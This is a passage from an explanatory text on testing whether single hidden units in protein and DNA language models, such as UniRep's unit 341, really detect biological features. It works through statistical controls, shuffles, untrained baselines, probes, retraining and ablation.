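To look for secondary structure, Alley and colleagues ran UniRep on 3,720 single-domain proteins from SCOP, a database that classifies protein structures, and saved the hidden state at every position. A domain is a part of a protein that folds on its own. They then correlated each unit's activation with the helix and sheet labels. Unit 341 had a correlation of 0.33 with helix and −0.35 with sheet, and they describe it as a "single neuron that discriminated beta sheets from alpha helices".

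Squaring the correlations shows that the helix label accounts for only 11% of the variance in the unit's activation, and the sheet label for 12%.

It also helps to work out what correlations of this size mean for individual positions. Suppose that 35% of positions are in helices, 20% in sheets and 45% in neither, which is roughly typical, and that the unit's values in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The correlations then fix how far apart the three curves are:

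| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Random helix position against random position outside helices | Unit is higher in the helix about 70% of the time |
| Random helix position against random sheet position | Unit is higher in the helix about 81% of the time |
| Labelling every position with the two best cutoffs | About 51% correct |
| Labelling every position "neither" | 45% correct |

"Discriminated" is therefore a fair word for a tendency when the only choice is between helix and sheet. It is too strong if readers take it to mean that the unit's value shows which structure a given amino acid belongs to. The sentiment neuron was much closer to a detector, although the comparison is rough because its value was based on a whole review.

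### The best of 1,900 units

Alley and colleagues picked unit 341 because its correlations were high, so they need to be compared with the highest correlations expected by chance among 1,900 units. Those chance values depend on how many data points went into the correlation, a number the preprint does not give.

The reported p-values allow an estimate. They are below 10⁻⁵ for helix and below 2 × 10⁻⁶ for sheet. The usual test of a correlation *r* over *n* independent points uses

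t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to 172 points for *r* = 0.33, and a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to 176 points for *r* = −0.35. These similar counts suggest that the p-value bounds were rounded from the calculated values and that both correlations used roughly 170 to 180 points.

This does not fit the Methods section. Even if the 3,720 domains averaged only 100 letters, they would supply 372,000 positions, and a correlation of 0.33 would have a p-value with thousands of zeros after the decimal point. One value per domain would still give a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰. The published p-values may come from a smaller sample, possibly a single protein. The supplement to the journal version, *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-based deep representation learning*, does give a sample size for a related result, a correlation of 0.38 between a combination of units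 and how exposed each amino acid is to water. That sample is the 348 amino acids of one protein, bovine rhodopsin.

With 170 independent points, a unit unrelated to secondary structure has a correlation stronger than 0.27 in either direction about 0.04% of the time, so the best of 1,900 such units would typically reach about 0.27. Unit 341 is above that. Multiplying its p-values by 1,900, a simple and strict correction for selection, gives 0.019 for helix and 0.004 for sheet. Both correlations remain significant at the usual 5% level, though the margin for helix is thin. Alley and colleagues examined secondary structure on several datasets and looked at other properties, and every extra search calls for a larger correction.

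The bigger problem is that positions in a protein are not independent. A helix is a run of neighbouring letters with the same label, and a recurrent unit carries over part of its value from one letter to the next. If the 170 points are consecutive positions in one protein and contain only about 30 independent values, the best of 1,900 meaningless units would reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance, and 0.33 would be unremarkable. If the correlation holds across all 3,720 domains, as the Methods section describes, chance is an implausible explanation, because even with only 30,000 independent values the best meaningless unit would reach about 0.02.

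The main reason to think unit 341's correlation is not due to chance is therefore the size of the SCOP dataset, and the p-values add little. Correlating each unit within each protein would show how much the relationship varies between proteins, which a single pooled correlation cannot reveal.

### Averages along helices and sheets

Alley and colleagues also cut every continuous helix and sheet segment out of the SCOP proteins, along with flanking letters equal to 30% of the segment's length on each side. This gave about 14,000 helices and 20,000 sheet segments. They plotted the unit's average activation against relative position, which aligned the start and end of every segment. They took the resulting pattern to mean that the unit encodes features of both shapes, beyond individual amino acids.

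These averages come from thousands of segments, so a few unusual proteins cannot produce them. They also include the flanks, which show whether the activation changes near the edge of a segment or is high throughout proteins that contain many helices. The correlation alone can't show this, because a unit that followed the overall type of protein could correlate with helix labels without responding to any particular helix.

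The averages do not show how reliable the unit is in a single segment. The random error of an average over 14,000 helices is less than 1% of the unit's standard deviation, so even a very weak preference would produce a smooth, convincing curve, although the values for individual helices and sheets would overlap widely.

Aligning by relative position also blurs the reading lag. If the unit takes three letters to respond, the response appears 60% of the way along a five-letter helix but 10% of the way along a 30-letter one, and the average mixes these positions. Aligning the segments at their first letter, without stretching them, would keep the lag visible.

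In *Speaking to nature*, a commentary on the preprint, Bojar (2019) mistakes an average for a measure of individual accuracy. Bojar writes that UniRep's predictions for 64,800 mutants of a fluorescent protein correlated with experiment at 0.98, but the preprint reports that figure for a curve of average brightness against number of mutations. The 64,800 mutants were a computer-generated control set whose brightness nobody had measured. Bojar also describes the network as having gained implicit knowledge of secondary structure, but a correlation of 0.33 in one unit is far too weak to support that claim.

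### The Lac repressor and a designed protein

The preprint illustrates the unit with two proteins. One is the Lac repressor, a bacterial protein that binds DNA and switches off the genes for digesting lactose. Alley and colleagues coloured its three-dimensional structure by the activation of unit 341 and judged that the picture agreed with the statistics. Such a picture shows one row of an activation map on the folded protein chain. It makes helices and sheets easy to see, but it has the same weakness as any single map, because the researchers chose the protein and compared colour with shape by eye.

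Alley and colleagues report that unit 341 detected the helices of HHH_0142, a small protein that other researchers designed on a computer. Designed proteins made up about one ten-millionth of UniRep's training data, so the unit's response is unlikely to come from UniRep having memorised related proteins.

HHH_0142 is a weak test of whether the unit can tell helices from other structures, though, because the protein is three helices (the three Hs in its name) joined by short loops. A unit that was high everywhere would be right at most positions. The same collection of designs includes proteins named EHEE and EEHEE, where E stands for a strand. Plotting the unit's activation on one of these would have tested whether it drops in the strands.

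### Amino-acid preferences

The amino acids alanine, leucine and glutamate are common in helices, valine and isoleucine are common in sheets, and proline and glycine are rare in the middle of helices. In Chou and Fasman's table from the 1970s, glutamate is about 1.5 times as frequent in helices as in proteins overall, and proline about 0.6 times. These differences in composition are the protein counterpart of AT-richness in the GATA example. A unit's activation can follow helices because the unit responds to amino acids that are common in them.

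A unit whose value was just the helix preference of the current letter would have an estimated correlation of about 0.2 with helix. A recurrent unit can do better by averaging over recent letters, because a helix is a run of several letters. If helices are ten letters long on average and letters are otherwise independent, the mean preference of the last seven letters has a correlation of about 0.3, very close to the 0.33 of unit 341.

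The preprint does not compare the unit with a running average of amino-acid preferences, which would be the most useful comparison. The estimate above is rough and could be off by several hundredths in either direction, but it shows that a unit that tracks only composition could reach the published correlation.

The average along segments doesn't settle this either. A running average covers several neighboring amino acids, so its value also changes at the edges of a helix. Amino acid preferences vary within helices as well. In *Analysis of an optimal hidden Markov model for secondary structure prediction*, Martin, Gibrat and Rodolphe (2006) fitted a model that moves through a series of states along the chain, each with its own amino acid probabilities. The best model had 15 states for helices, 9 for strands and 12 for everything else. If the typical amino acids at the start of a helix differ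 from those in its middle, the activation of a unit that follows composition alone will also vary along the helix.

Whether to call such a unit a "helix unit" depends partly on definition. An early method predicted helices by averaging preferences over neighbouring letters, so a unit that does this is a crude helix predictor. But a helix also has a characteristic order of letters. Many helices lie on a protein's surface with one side facing inwards, so their water-avoiding letters recur every three or four positions. In a strand at the surface, these letters tend to alternate with other letters. Shuffling the letters inside each helix removes this spacing but keeps the composition, so if the average activation of unit 341 stayed the same after shuffling, the unit would be following composition.

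### Reading the whole hidden state

Besides examining single units, researchers can use a probe to study what a network's hidden state contains. They freeze the network, save all 1,900 activations at each position, and train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the position is in a helix, a sheet or neither. The classifier can combine units that each carry a little of the information, so it can detect patterns spread across many units that a search for single units would miss.

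Probes need their own controls. With 1,900 weights for each label, a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training proteins, so it has to be tested on whole proteins left out of training. The same probing method should also be applied to the states of an untrained network with random weights, because those states still carry traces of the last few amino acids the network read, which are enough to predict some secondary structure.

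Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, compared whole-state representations on five protein tasks, including secondary structure prediction. For that task, they trained on 8,678 proteins and tested on three separate sets, in which no protein shared more than 25% of its letters with a training protein. The table shows the share of amino acids that a classifier labelled correctly as helix, strand or other.

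| Input to the classifier | CB513 (513 proteins) | TS115 (115 proteins) | CASP12 (21 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot letters | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LSTM without pretraining | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UniRep's mLSTM, pretrained | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, pretrained | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Features from alignments | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

UniRep's architecture improved on the plain letters by four or five percentage points, while features from alignments with related proteins, a much older source of information, improved on the letters by eight to eleven points. NetSurfP-2.0, a specialised program that also uses alignments, reached 0.85 on CB513.

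The gap between the 0.73 and the estimated 51% for unit 341 can't simply be attributed to the other 1,899 units, because the TAPE classifier is powerful. It has two convolutional layers, with filters 129 and 257 letters wide, followed by two bidirectional LSTM layers of 1,024 units, and it reached 0.69 when given only the letters. Rao and colleagues also let training adjust the pretrained network, so the states behind the final score are no longer those of a pure next-letter model. And they retrained UniRep's architecture on Pfam, a database of protein domains, so the row does not describe the exact network that contains unit 341.

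The table shows that next-letter training gives a strong classifier a modest improvement. Measuring how much of this information one unit holds would take three numbers from the same frozen network: the accuracy of the best single unit, of a linear probe on all the units, and of the same probe on a window of letters. The probe would also need states from a few letters further on, because UniRep reads in only one direction, while TAPE's classifier reads in both.

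Alley and colleagues expected the code for exposure to water to be spread over several units, so they fitted a linear combination of units with an L1 penalty, as the GenomeNet script does. This combination gave the 0.38 correlation on rhodopsin, the protein they displayed. Even though it was fitted to track exposure, it shared only about 14% of its variance with the measured values on that protein.

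### Protein models after UniRep

Researchers still use UniRep, mostly as a ready-made description of a protein. Two papers use its vector this way, and neither use depends on unit 341 having a meaning. *An artificial intelligence-based approach for identifying the proteins regulating liquid–liquid phase separation* uses the vector alongside the output of ProtT5, a Transformer trained on large protein databases. *iBitter-HF* combines it with hand-made features and notes that the vector is harder to interpret than those features and does not correspond to any single physical or chemical property.

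Bojar had proposed attention, the mechanism behind Transformers, as the next step for protein models, and the field adopted it. Language models have also gone from revealing hints of secondary structure to predicting the full fold. *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* (2022) describes a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from one sequence, without an alignment, which is useful for proteins with no known relatives and for newly designed ones.

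Some researchers still work with single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) studied Transformers trained on text. They found that individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, describe the computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, 2025) gave every neuron of a protein language model a written description. They then used the neurons' activations to steer the model towards proteins with chosen properties, including alpha helices and zinc fingers (small folds held together by a zinc ion).

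Steering intervenes on the model, so it is a more direct test than the one Alley and colleagues applied to unit 341. But a neuron that makes the model choose more alanine and glutamate will also produce more helices, so steering towards helices still needs a comparison with random sequences of the same amino-acid composition.

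## Why a unit can look biological without meaning much

Letter composition alone could explain the GATA unit in the invented map and much of what unit 341 does in UniRep. Several other ordinary causes can also make a unit's activity match a motif or a helix, and most of them can't be seen in the map. To detect them, a researcher has to change the sequences, test an untrained network, retrain the network or count the matches differently. These checks are in addition to those for a fixed position (the problem with deepTarget's map) and for picking the best of many units.

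### Letter composition and short words

Many transcription factors bind sites that contain the letter pair CG, such as those of MYC (CACGTG), SP1 (GGGCGG), CREB (TGACGTCA) and NRF1 (GCGCATGCGC). In the human genome, CG is about a fifth to a quarter as common as expected from the frequencies of C and G, and it clusters near the starts of genes, where many factors bind. A unit whose activation jumps at every CG and then decays would be active at all four motifs, and a researcher who looked only at SP1 sites could easily name it the SP1 unit.

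The usual control is to shuffle the sequences and run the network again. Shuffling single letters keeps the G and C content but changes the number of CG pairs. In most human DNA it creates more of them, so the CG unit would respond differently to real and shuffled DNA without detecting any motif. A better shuffle keeps the count of every neighbouring pair. The program represents each letter as a point and each neighbouring pair in the sequence as an arrow from its first letter to its second, then picks a random path that follows every arrow once. For example, AGATAAGC can become AATAGAGC. Both strings contain AG twice and AA, AT, GA, GC and TA once, but only the first contains a GATA site. The average activation of a unit that needs the whole site therefore differs between real and shuffled sequences, while that of a unit that follows composition or a two-letter word stays about the same.

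This shuffle breaks up most three-letter words, so a unit that responds to GAT alone still looks like a GATA detector. Preserving the counts of three-letter words solves that. The original shuffle also spreads the letters evenly along the sequence, although the middle of a ChIP-seq region often has a different composition from its ends. A unit that follows local G and C content would then show a band in the middle of the real sequences but not the shuffled ones. Shuffling within blocks of 20 or 30 letters roughly preserves the local composition.

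*Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) describes a way to pass the internal activations of a DNA model into a language model, which then answers questions about genes. On 7,208 test questions, four language models were 17 to 26 percentage points more accurate with the real DNA than with shuffled DNA. Shuffled DNA was no more useful than a sham input (differences of −0.4 to +0.6 points), and neither was DNA from another gene (−0.6 to +0.2 points). The second control is stricter because another gene's DNA has natural composition and natural short words. These results make it unlikely that the correct answers came from composition, but they test the DNA model's whole output and don't apply to any single unit.

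Composition can also hide a motif that a network does detect. In the 2019 dissertation *Explainable Deep Learning Models For Biological Sequence Classification*, Budach trained a convolutional network to distinguish regions bound by the protein CTCF from regions bound by GR, the cortisol receptor. Some first-layer filters had clearly learned the motifs of CTCF, GR and a third factor, JUN. Budach then generated the input that most strongly activates each output unit. The CTCF input showed little more than a preference for G and C, and the GR input showed fragments of two or three letters. Budach attributes this to the binding sites lying near the middle of the regions but not at exactly the same position, which blurs them in a single generated input.

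### Untrained networks

An untrained recurrent network already responds to recent letters. Suppose the plain network hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b) has small random weights, and multiplying by U at least halves the distance between any two hidden states. When two sequences have the same letter at step t, W xₜ is the same for both, and tanh never increases a difference, so the distance between their states at least halves. After six shared letters in a row, the distance is at most 1/64 of its original value, so the network reaches almost the same state each time it reads TGATAA, whatever came before.

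In a network with random weights, if a unit's value depends mostly on the last three letters, one of the 64 three-letter words gives the highest value. With 1,000 such units, each word should give the highest value for about 16 of them. Some units will therefore peak after ATA, and their rows in a map of GATA sites will show neat repeated marks.

Specialists have known about this effect for decades. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen showed that the states of randomly generated networks form clusters, and argued that clustering therefore reveals little about how a trained network does its task. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that the clusters in untrained networks correspond to the last few symbols read. They also extracted working next-symbol predictors from these networks. Tiňo,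 Hammer and Bodén trace the effect to the standard practice of starting training from small weights.

The control is to run the same procedure, including the search for the best unit, on untrained copies of the network with several different sets of random weights. Training usually makes weights larger, which can lengthen a network's memory, so an untrained copy may be too weak a control. Randomly rearranging the trained weights within each matrix gives a stricter one, because it keeps their sizes but destroys their learned arrangement.

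*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared trained and untrained versions of an English-to-German translation model. A classifier was given all 1,000 LSTM units that process the English sentence. With the untrained model, it could find full stops but did poorly on almost all higher-level features, such as verb phrases. With the trained model, it found many of these too. Single units that correlated strongly with a feature appeared only in the trained model. Matches with single letters or very short words therefore most need checking against an untrained model.

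Pretraining a genome model can bring only a small advantage. *Genomic Foundationless Models* (Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with random-weight copies on 52 tasks. The random copies performed surprisingly well, and pretraining brought modest gains that depended on how the model divides DNA into pieces. When a classifier can read a biological property from a genome model's activations, the result means little without the score for a random-weight copy.

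### Concepts spread over many units

Suppose a network keeps track of two things: whether it has just read a GATA site, and whether the surrounding region is rich in G and C. Write each as +1 for yes and −1 for no. If unit A holds half their sum and unit B holds half their difference, the map looks like this:

| | GATA site, GC-rich | GATA site, AT-rich | No site, GC-rich | No site, AT-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
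| Unit A | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither unit follows the GATA site. Unit A, for example, has the same value at a site in AT-rich DNA as at a GC-rich stretch with no site. The next layer can still recover the site perfectly by adding the two units' values. A researcher who compares GATA sites near gene starts, which are often GC-rich, with AT-rich background DNA sees only the first and last columns, where unit A looks like a perfect GATA detector.

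The problem grows with the number of concepts. If 50 independent properties are mixed evenly over 50 units, the squared correlations between one property and all the units add up to 1, so each unit has a correlation of 1/√50, or about 0.14, with that property. No row of the map would show the property, although a linear probe on all 50 units could read it without error.

Sellam and colleagues estimated how many units a recurrent translation model uses to represent different grammatical features. For each feature, they trained a classifier with an L1 penalty on one 500-unit layer and counted the units that kept a non-zero weight. The classifiers kept 9 units for punctuation such as full stops, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", and 372 for verbs. The counts depend on the strength of the penalty, and many of the 372 weights may be tiny, but the order is plausible. A few characters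 or words identify punctuation and conjunctions, whereas there are many verbs and recognizing them depends on context. If biological models behave similarly, single units may fairly often track a letter or a short word, but only rarely an enhancer or an enzyme's active site.

Ching and colleagues noted that several neurons often describe a pattern together, which is a drawback of drawing the pattern that most activates one neuron. Shickel and Rashidi also warn that in the higher layers of a network the meaning lies in groups of neurons. The gates of an LSTM may lead it to store some concepts in single cells, as with the sentiment neuron, but they do not guarantee it. As with UniRep, comparing the best single unit with a probe on the whole state would show how much that unit's map leaves out.

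### The strongest activations

Researchers usually name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as they do when they cut out and stack the windows that activate a filter most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how, in a Transformer trained on English text, this method can make a unit appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same happens with linear combinations (weighted sums) of unit activations.

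"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text. If a network places similar inputs near each other, the inputs furthest out in almost any direction will often be neighbours, so a unit's top examples will often have something in common whether or not the unit has a clear meaning.

The other cause is that common text datasets cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so someone who uses one dataset may find one meaning for a unit and have no reason to doubt it. Biological datasets are also narrow. The windows that most activate a unit could share one pattern in gene starts, another in protein-coding DNA and a third in repeated DNA.

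Top examples can mislead even within a single dataset, as the invented example below shows. A researcher runs a unit on a million random 20-letter windows and ranks them by activation. About 3% of the windows contain a GATA word on one strand or the other by chance.

| Rank by activation | Share with a GATA word | Number with a GATA word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 95% | 95 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 40% | 360 |
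| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9% | 810 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 4% | 3,600 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 2.9% | 26,100 |

The top hundred windows would give a clean GATA logo with an excellent match in JASPAR. But the bottom nine tenths of the ranking contain 84% of the windows that have a GATA word, close to the 90% expected if the unit's activation were unrelated to GATA. The unit is a poor GATA detector, and something else must account for most of its activity.

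To check whether a unit detects a biological feature, a researcher can sample windows from the whole range of its activations and from more than one kind of sequence, then describe what the unit seems to detect. The researcher can use that description to predict the unit's activation on new sequences and measure how well the prediction fits. The researcher should also run this test on randomly weighted sums of units, because there is no special reason to label a unit that scores no better than they do.

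### Training the network again

Because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, a second training run may put a GATA detector in a different row, or may not produce one at all. To find out, a researcher trains several copies of the model that differ only in their random starting weights, runs them on the same sequences, and matches each unit in one copy to the unit in another with the most similar activations. Repeating the matching with an untrained copy shows how much similarity arises by chance.

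A unit can be an accident of one training run and disappear on retraining, even if the network learns the same information again. In the example with units A and B, a second run could mix the two properties in different proportions. A probe would detect the GATA site equally well from both networks, although no unit in one had a close match in the other.

DNA seems to leave more room for such accidents than text does. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained 15 Transformers of the same size, five on English and ten on plant genomes. Five of the DNA models read the genome in six-letter pieces and five in pieces of varying length. The models in each group of five were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers then compared the vectors that two models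 use for each piece before taking context into account. For the last column of the table, they first rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible.

| Training data | Same nearest neighbour | Overlap of ten nearest | Cosine similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DNA, varying pieces | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| DNA, six-letter pieces | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

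The likely cause is that DNA is hard to predict. With 4,096 possible pieces, a model that is certain about a hidden piece differs from uniform guessing by 12 bits. The text models differed from uniform guessing by more than 10 bits, the DNA models with varying pieces by about 3, and those with six-letter pieces by less than 1. When many answers are almost equally good, the data do little to make two training runs reach the same solution.

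These measurements come from Transformers and their input vectors, so they don't directly show how often a hidden unit in a recurrent network would reappear after retraining. But recurrent models are trained on the same unpredictable data. GenomeNet, for example, predicts the next letter correctly 37% of the time. Because the rotation allows for different mixtures of the same properties, the arbitrary choice of units can't fully explain the lower agreement between DNA models.

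Whole models can also differ between training runs. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* compares its method with trained adaptors, small networks that learn to connect the DNA model to the language model. In one run, the adaptor for the largest language model scored only 0.8 points higher with real DNA than with shuffled DNA. A researcher who had done only that run would have concluded that the approach doesn't work.

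### Related sequences counted as separate evidence

A thousand matches are strong evidence if they are independent, but biological sequences often share an ancestor. The human genome, for example, contains more than a million copies of Alu, a stretch of about 300 letters that spread by copying itself. If a unit responds to some part of Alu, its top thousand windows could all come from these copies. Because the copies descend from one sequence, the windows would line up into a clean pattern that looks like a widespread binding motif.

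A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that *n* related ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

Suppose a unit's activation matches a binding site in 10,000 proteins, which belong to 200 families of 50. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 10,000 proteins provide only about as much evidence as 222 independent ones. Treating all 10,000 as independent makes the margin of error nearly seven times too small.

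Protein models readily learn to recognize protein families. *RumiFold* (2026) studies sparse-autoencoder features in a language model that folds proteins. It labels a feature only if the feature predicts an annotation on held-out proteins better than features from an untrained autoencoder do. Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or domain, and were active on only a few amino acids in each member. If those amino acids lie in the active site of every enzyme in a family, the feature will correlate well with "active site" without responding to active sites in general. Testing the feature on new proteins doesn't reveal this if they belong to the same families as the original proteins, so the researcher has to hold out whole families.

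Related sequences can be handled by keeping one from each group of relatives, or by taking the groups into account when calculating the uncertainty. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* has 7,208 questions about 2,471 genes in 1,535 clusters, an average of 4.7 per cluster. If the correlation within clusters (ρ) were 0.5, they would be worth about 2,500 independent questions. The paper calculates its margins of error with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random and recalculates the result. For the smallest language model, the gain from real DNA was 22.2 points, with a 95% interval from 19.8 to 25.0. The same method would work for the correlation between a unit and a motif, with clusters of related sequences in place of clusters of genes.

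### Tests with a known answer

Researchers rarely know what a unit in a biological model should detect, but they can create a case where they do know by planting motifs in random sequences. Budach made 10,000 positive sequences of 140 letters. Half contained a run of ten Cs and a run of ten Gs, and the other half contained a run of ten As and a run of ten Ts, always at the same positions. The 10,000 negative sequences contained no planted motif. Budach trained a small network with two convolutional layers on these data, then generated the input that most strongly activated each unit in every layer.

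In the first layer, as expected, each filter's generated input showed a short motif that agreed with the logo from the usual stacked windows. One filter responded to runs of A, and its windows came from 5,140 positive and 347 negative sequences. About 5,000 positive sequences contained a run of A, so this filter was a nearly clean detector of such runs.

The later layers gave misleading pictures. Filters in the second layer combined motifs that never occurred together in the data, such as the runs of A and G. In the next layer, some units showed all four motifs, and one had motifs in the right places but in the wrong order. The output unit for the negative class showed the four planted motifs in a different order from the positive sequences, although the negative sequences had no motifs. That order changed when Budach trained another network.

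A filter that combines A and G may really have a high activation when both are present, but that doesn't show that the two occur together in the data. With real genomes, there would have been no list of planted motifs to check this against. Budach advises great caution with such pictures and was not convinced that they are useful for biological sequences. A version of this test for recurrent networks should plant the motifs at random positions, since a recurrent unit could otherwise respond to position alone.

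DeepBase, a program by Sellam and colleagues, tests hidden units against hypotheses that the user writes as small functions. Each function assigns a number to every symbol of the input. For the sequence CTGATAAC, a function for GATA sites could give 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The user can also mark only the first and last symbols of a stretch, which suits a unit that responds at the end of a motif. DeepBase then measures how well each unit's activations fit each function, or how well a classifier can predict the function's values from the activations of a group of units.

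DeepBase scores every pairing of a hidden unit with a hypothesis. In a test on a model that completes database queries, 512 units and 190 hypotheses gave 97,280 pairs, and a 5% cutoff would pass nearly 5,000 of them by chance. DeepBase therefore includes a second test that changes the input. It keeps everything before a chosen symbol fixed and replaces that symbol in two ways, one that leaves the hypothesis true and one that makes it false. For the site TGATAA, changing the last letter to G keeps a valid GATA site, and changing it to C destroys it. The activation of a unit that really detects GATA sites should change much more with the C than with the G.

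To see whether this works, they trained a recurrent network with 16 units on strings of nested brackets and digits, and added a term to the training that forced four of the units to follow a chosen hypothesis. The results differed between hypotheses:

- **Detecting brackets.** The units that DeepBase selected passed the replacement test. Their activations changed in clearly different ways when a bracket became another bracket and when it became a digit. Randomly chosen units showed no such difference.
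- **Following the nesting depth.** No selected unit did better than random ones in the replacement test. Sellam and colleagues point out that this hypothesis is nearly the same as the network's own task of predicting the next character.
- **Detecting a depth of four.** The selected units fitted the hypothesis but failed the replacement test. In this language the digit 4 appears only at depth four, and the units had apparently learned to recognise the character 4.

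The last case is the closest to the problem in biology. The researchers had trained the units to follow "depth four" and the score was high, yet a simpler feature was enough to match that concept. In the same way, a unit that responds to ATA or a CG pair can fit a hypothesis about binding sites. The replacement test works only if someone thinks of the simpler feature and chooses replacements that distinguish it from the hypothesised one.

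### Correlated units as detectors and hypotheses

A unit that fails some of these controls can still be useful for a task such as finding GATA sites. A researcher can test it by measuring the share of known sites that it marks and the number of false marks on new, unrelated sequences. The sentiment neuron classified reviews well even though the rest of the network held much of the same information. Instability doesn't matter much either, since the researcher can save the trained network and keep using the same unit. Composition does matter, because a unit that responds to CG pairs may do well near gene starts and badly elsewhere, or in a species whose DNA has a different composition. The unit should also outperform a position weight matrix, which is simpler to run and easier to understand.

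Correlations can also suggest what to investigate next, even if they don't show how a network works. Budach inspected the motifs that networks had learned from eCLIP, a laboratory method for finding where proteins bind RNA, and noticed signs of a technical bias in the experiment. The resulting changes to the models and data gave more meaningful predictions. Checks with shuffled sequences or random weights take very little time compared with a laboratory experiment, so it makes sense to do both before testing a hypothesis experimentally.

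There is also evidence that hidden states often follow the right structure. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on artificial languages for which they knew exactly which states a correct reader must distinguish. In most of the cases they examined, similar hidden-state vectors corresponded to the same true state. Ching and colleagues, despite their warning about single neurons, also write that plotting the hidden state of a recurrent network "can also be instructive". But Muškardin and colleagues grouped whole hidden-state vectors from languages with strict rules, whereas a single row in a map of genomic DNA shows only one unit, and the rules of genomic DNA are loose and mostly unknown.

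## Testing whether the network uses what the map shows

A unit can pass every control on its activity and still have no effect on the network's predictions. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the unit and measuring whether the output changes. They can also change the input letters to test which parts of the sequence matter to the output. Neither test shows that biology works the same way, because that requires an experiment on real DNA or RNA.

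### Active units with no effect

In a simple recurrent classifier, the output layer multiplies each hidden value by a weight and adds up the products. A unit that is 1 at every GATA site and 0 elsewhere looks like a perfect GATA detector in the map, but if its output weight is 0, it adds nothing to the sum. If its weight is 2 and a second unit with the same activations has a weight of −2, their products cancel. Training may leave such units in place because they do not make the predictions worse.

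A unit's output weight isn't enough to tell whether the network uses the unit, because a recurrent network also feeds its hidden state back into the next step. In a GRU, the old state helps set both gates and the proposed new state, so a unit with an output weight near zero can still change what other units store.

Hidden states can also contain information in a form that the output layer cannot use. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) compared ways of combining the hidden states of three genome language models into one prediction per sequence, without training the models further. For two of them, the Nucleotide Transformer and HyenaDNA, averaging the states over all positions often did worse than other methods. A classifier that used the average would therefore have missed information that the states contained.

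### Ablating and clamping a unit

The most direct test is ablation. The researcher runs the network on test sequences, sets the unit to zero after every letter, and compares the predictions with the original ones. This removes the unit's effect on both the output layer and the other units. Cutting only the unit's connection to the output layer misses any effect it has through the other units.

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. A unit that stays near 0.8 on every sequence acts as a constant, and setting it to zero can shift all the predictions even if the unit has nothing to do with GATA sites. Setting it to its average value avoids most of this shift. It also helps to ablate the unit on sequences with and without the motif, since ablating a unit that the network uses to detect GATA sites should change the predictions more when a site is present.

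Either replacement can put the network into a state it never reached in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and if training included the altered states those interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them. By this standard, ablation suits a network trained with dropout on its hidden units, because training already switched off random units. In other networks, accuracy may drop sharply partly because the altered state is unlike those reached in training.

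Ablation can miss a unit that the network uses, because other units may compensate. In an invented example, units A, B and C are all 1 at a GATA site, and the output is A + B, capped at 1. Removing A alone leaves the output at 1, just as removing C does, even though the network uses A and not C.

| Units set to zero | A + B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
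| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A alone gives the same result as ablating C, although the network computes its output from A, not C. Ablating A and B together reveals the difference, but a researcher would have to know which units to ablate together. A layer of 30 units has 435 pairs, and UniRep's 1,900 units have about 1.8 million.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers. The strength of a unit's preference for one class of images poorly predicted how much its removal hurt the network's performance. Networks that generalised well also tolerated the loss of more units than networks that had memorised their training data. A small effect from ablating one unit in a good biological model would therefore not be surprising, and would not show that the unit is useless.

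Retraining a classifier after ablating a unit can show whether other units hold the same information, but not whether the original classifier depended on the ablated unit. For example, Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained classifier showed that other units held much of the same information as the sentiment neuron.

Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value, which need not be zero. If a researcher clamps the GATA unit high on sequences without a site and the predicted binding rises, the unit can drive the prediction. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features relies on the same principle. The most informative version also changes the sequence. The researcher destroys the GATA site, records the fall in the prediction, and then runs the mutated sequence again with the unit clamped to the values it had on the original. If the prediction recovers, the unit can carry the effect of the site to the output.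 If it recovers only partly, the site probably also affects the output by other routes.

### Changing the letters of the input

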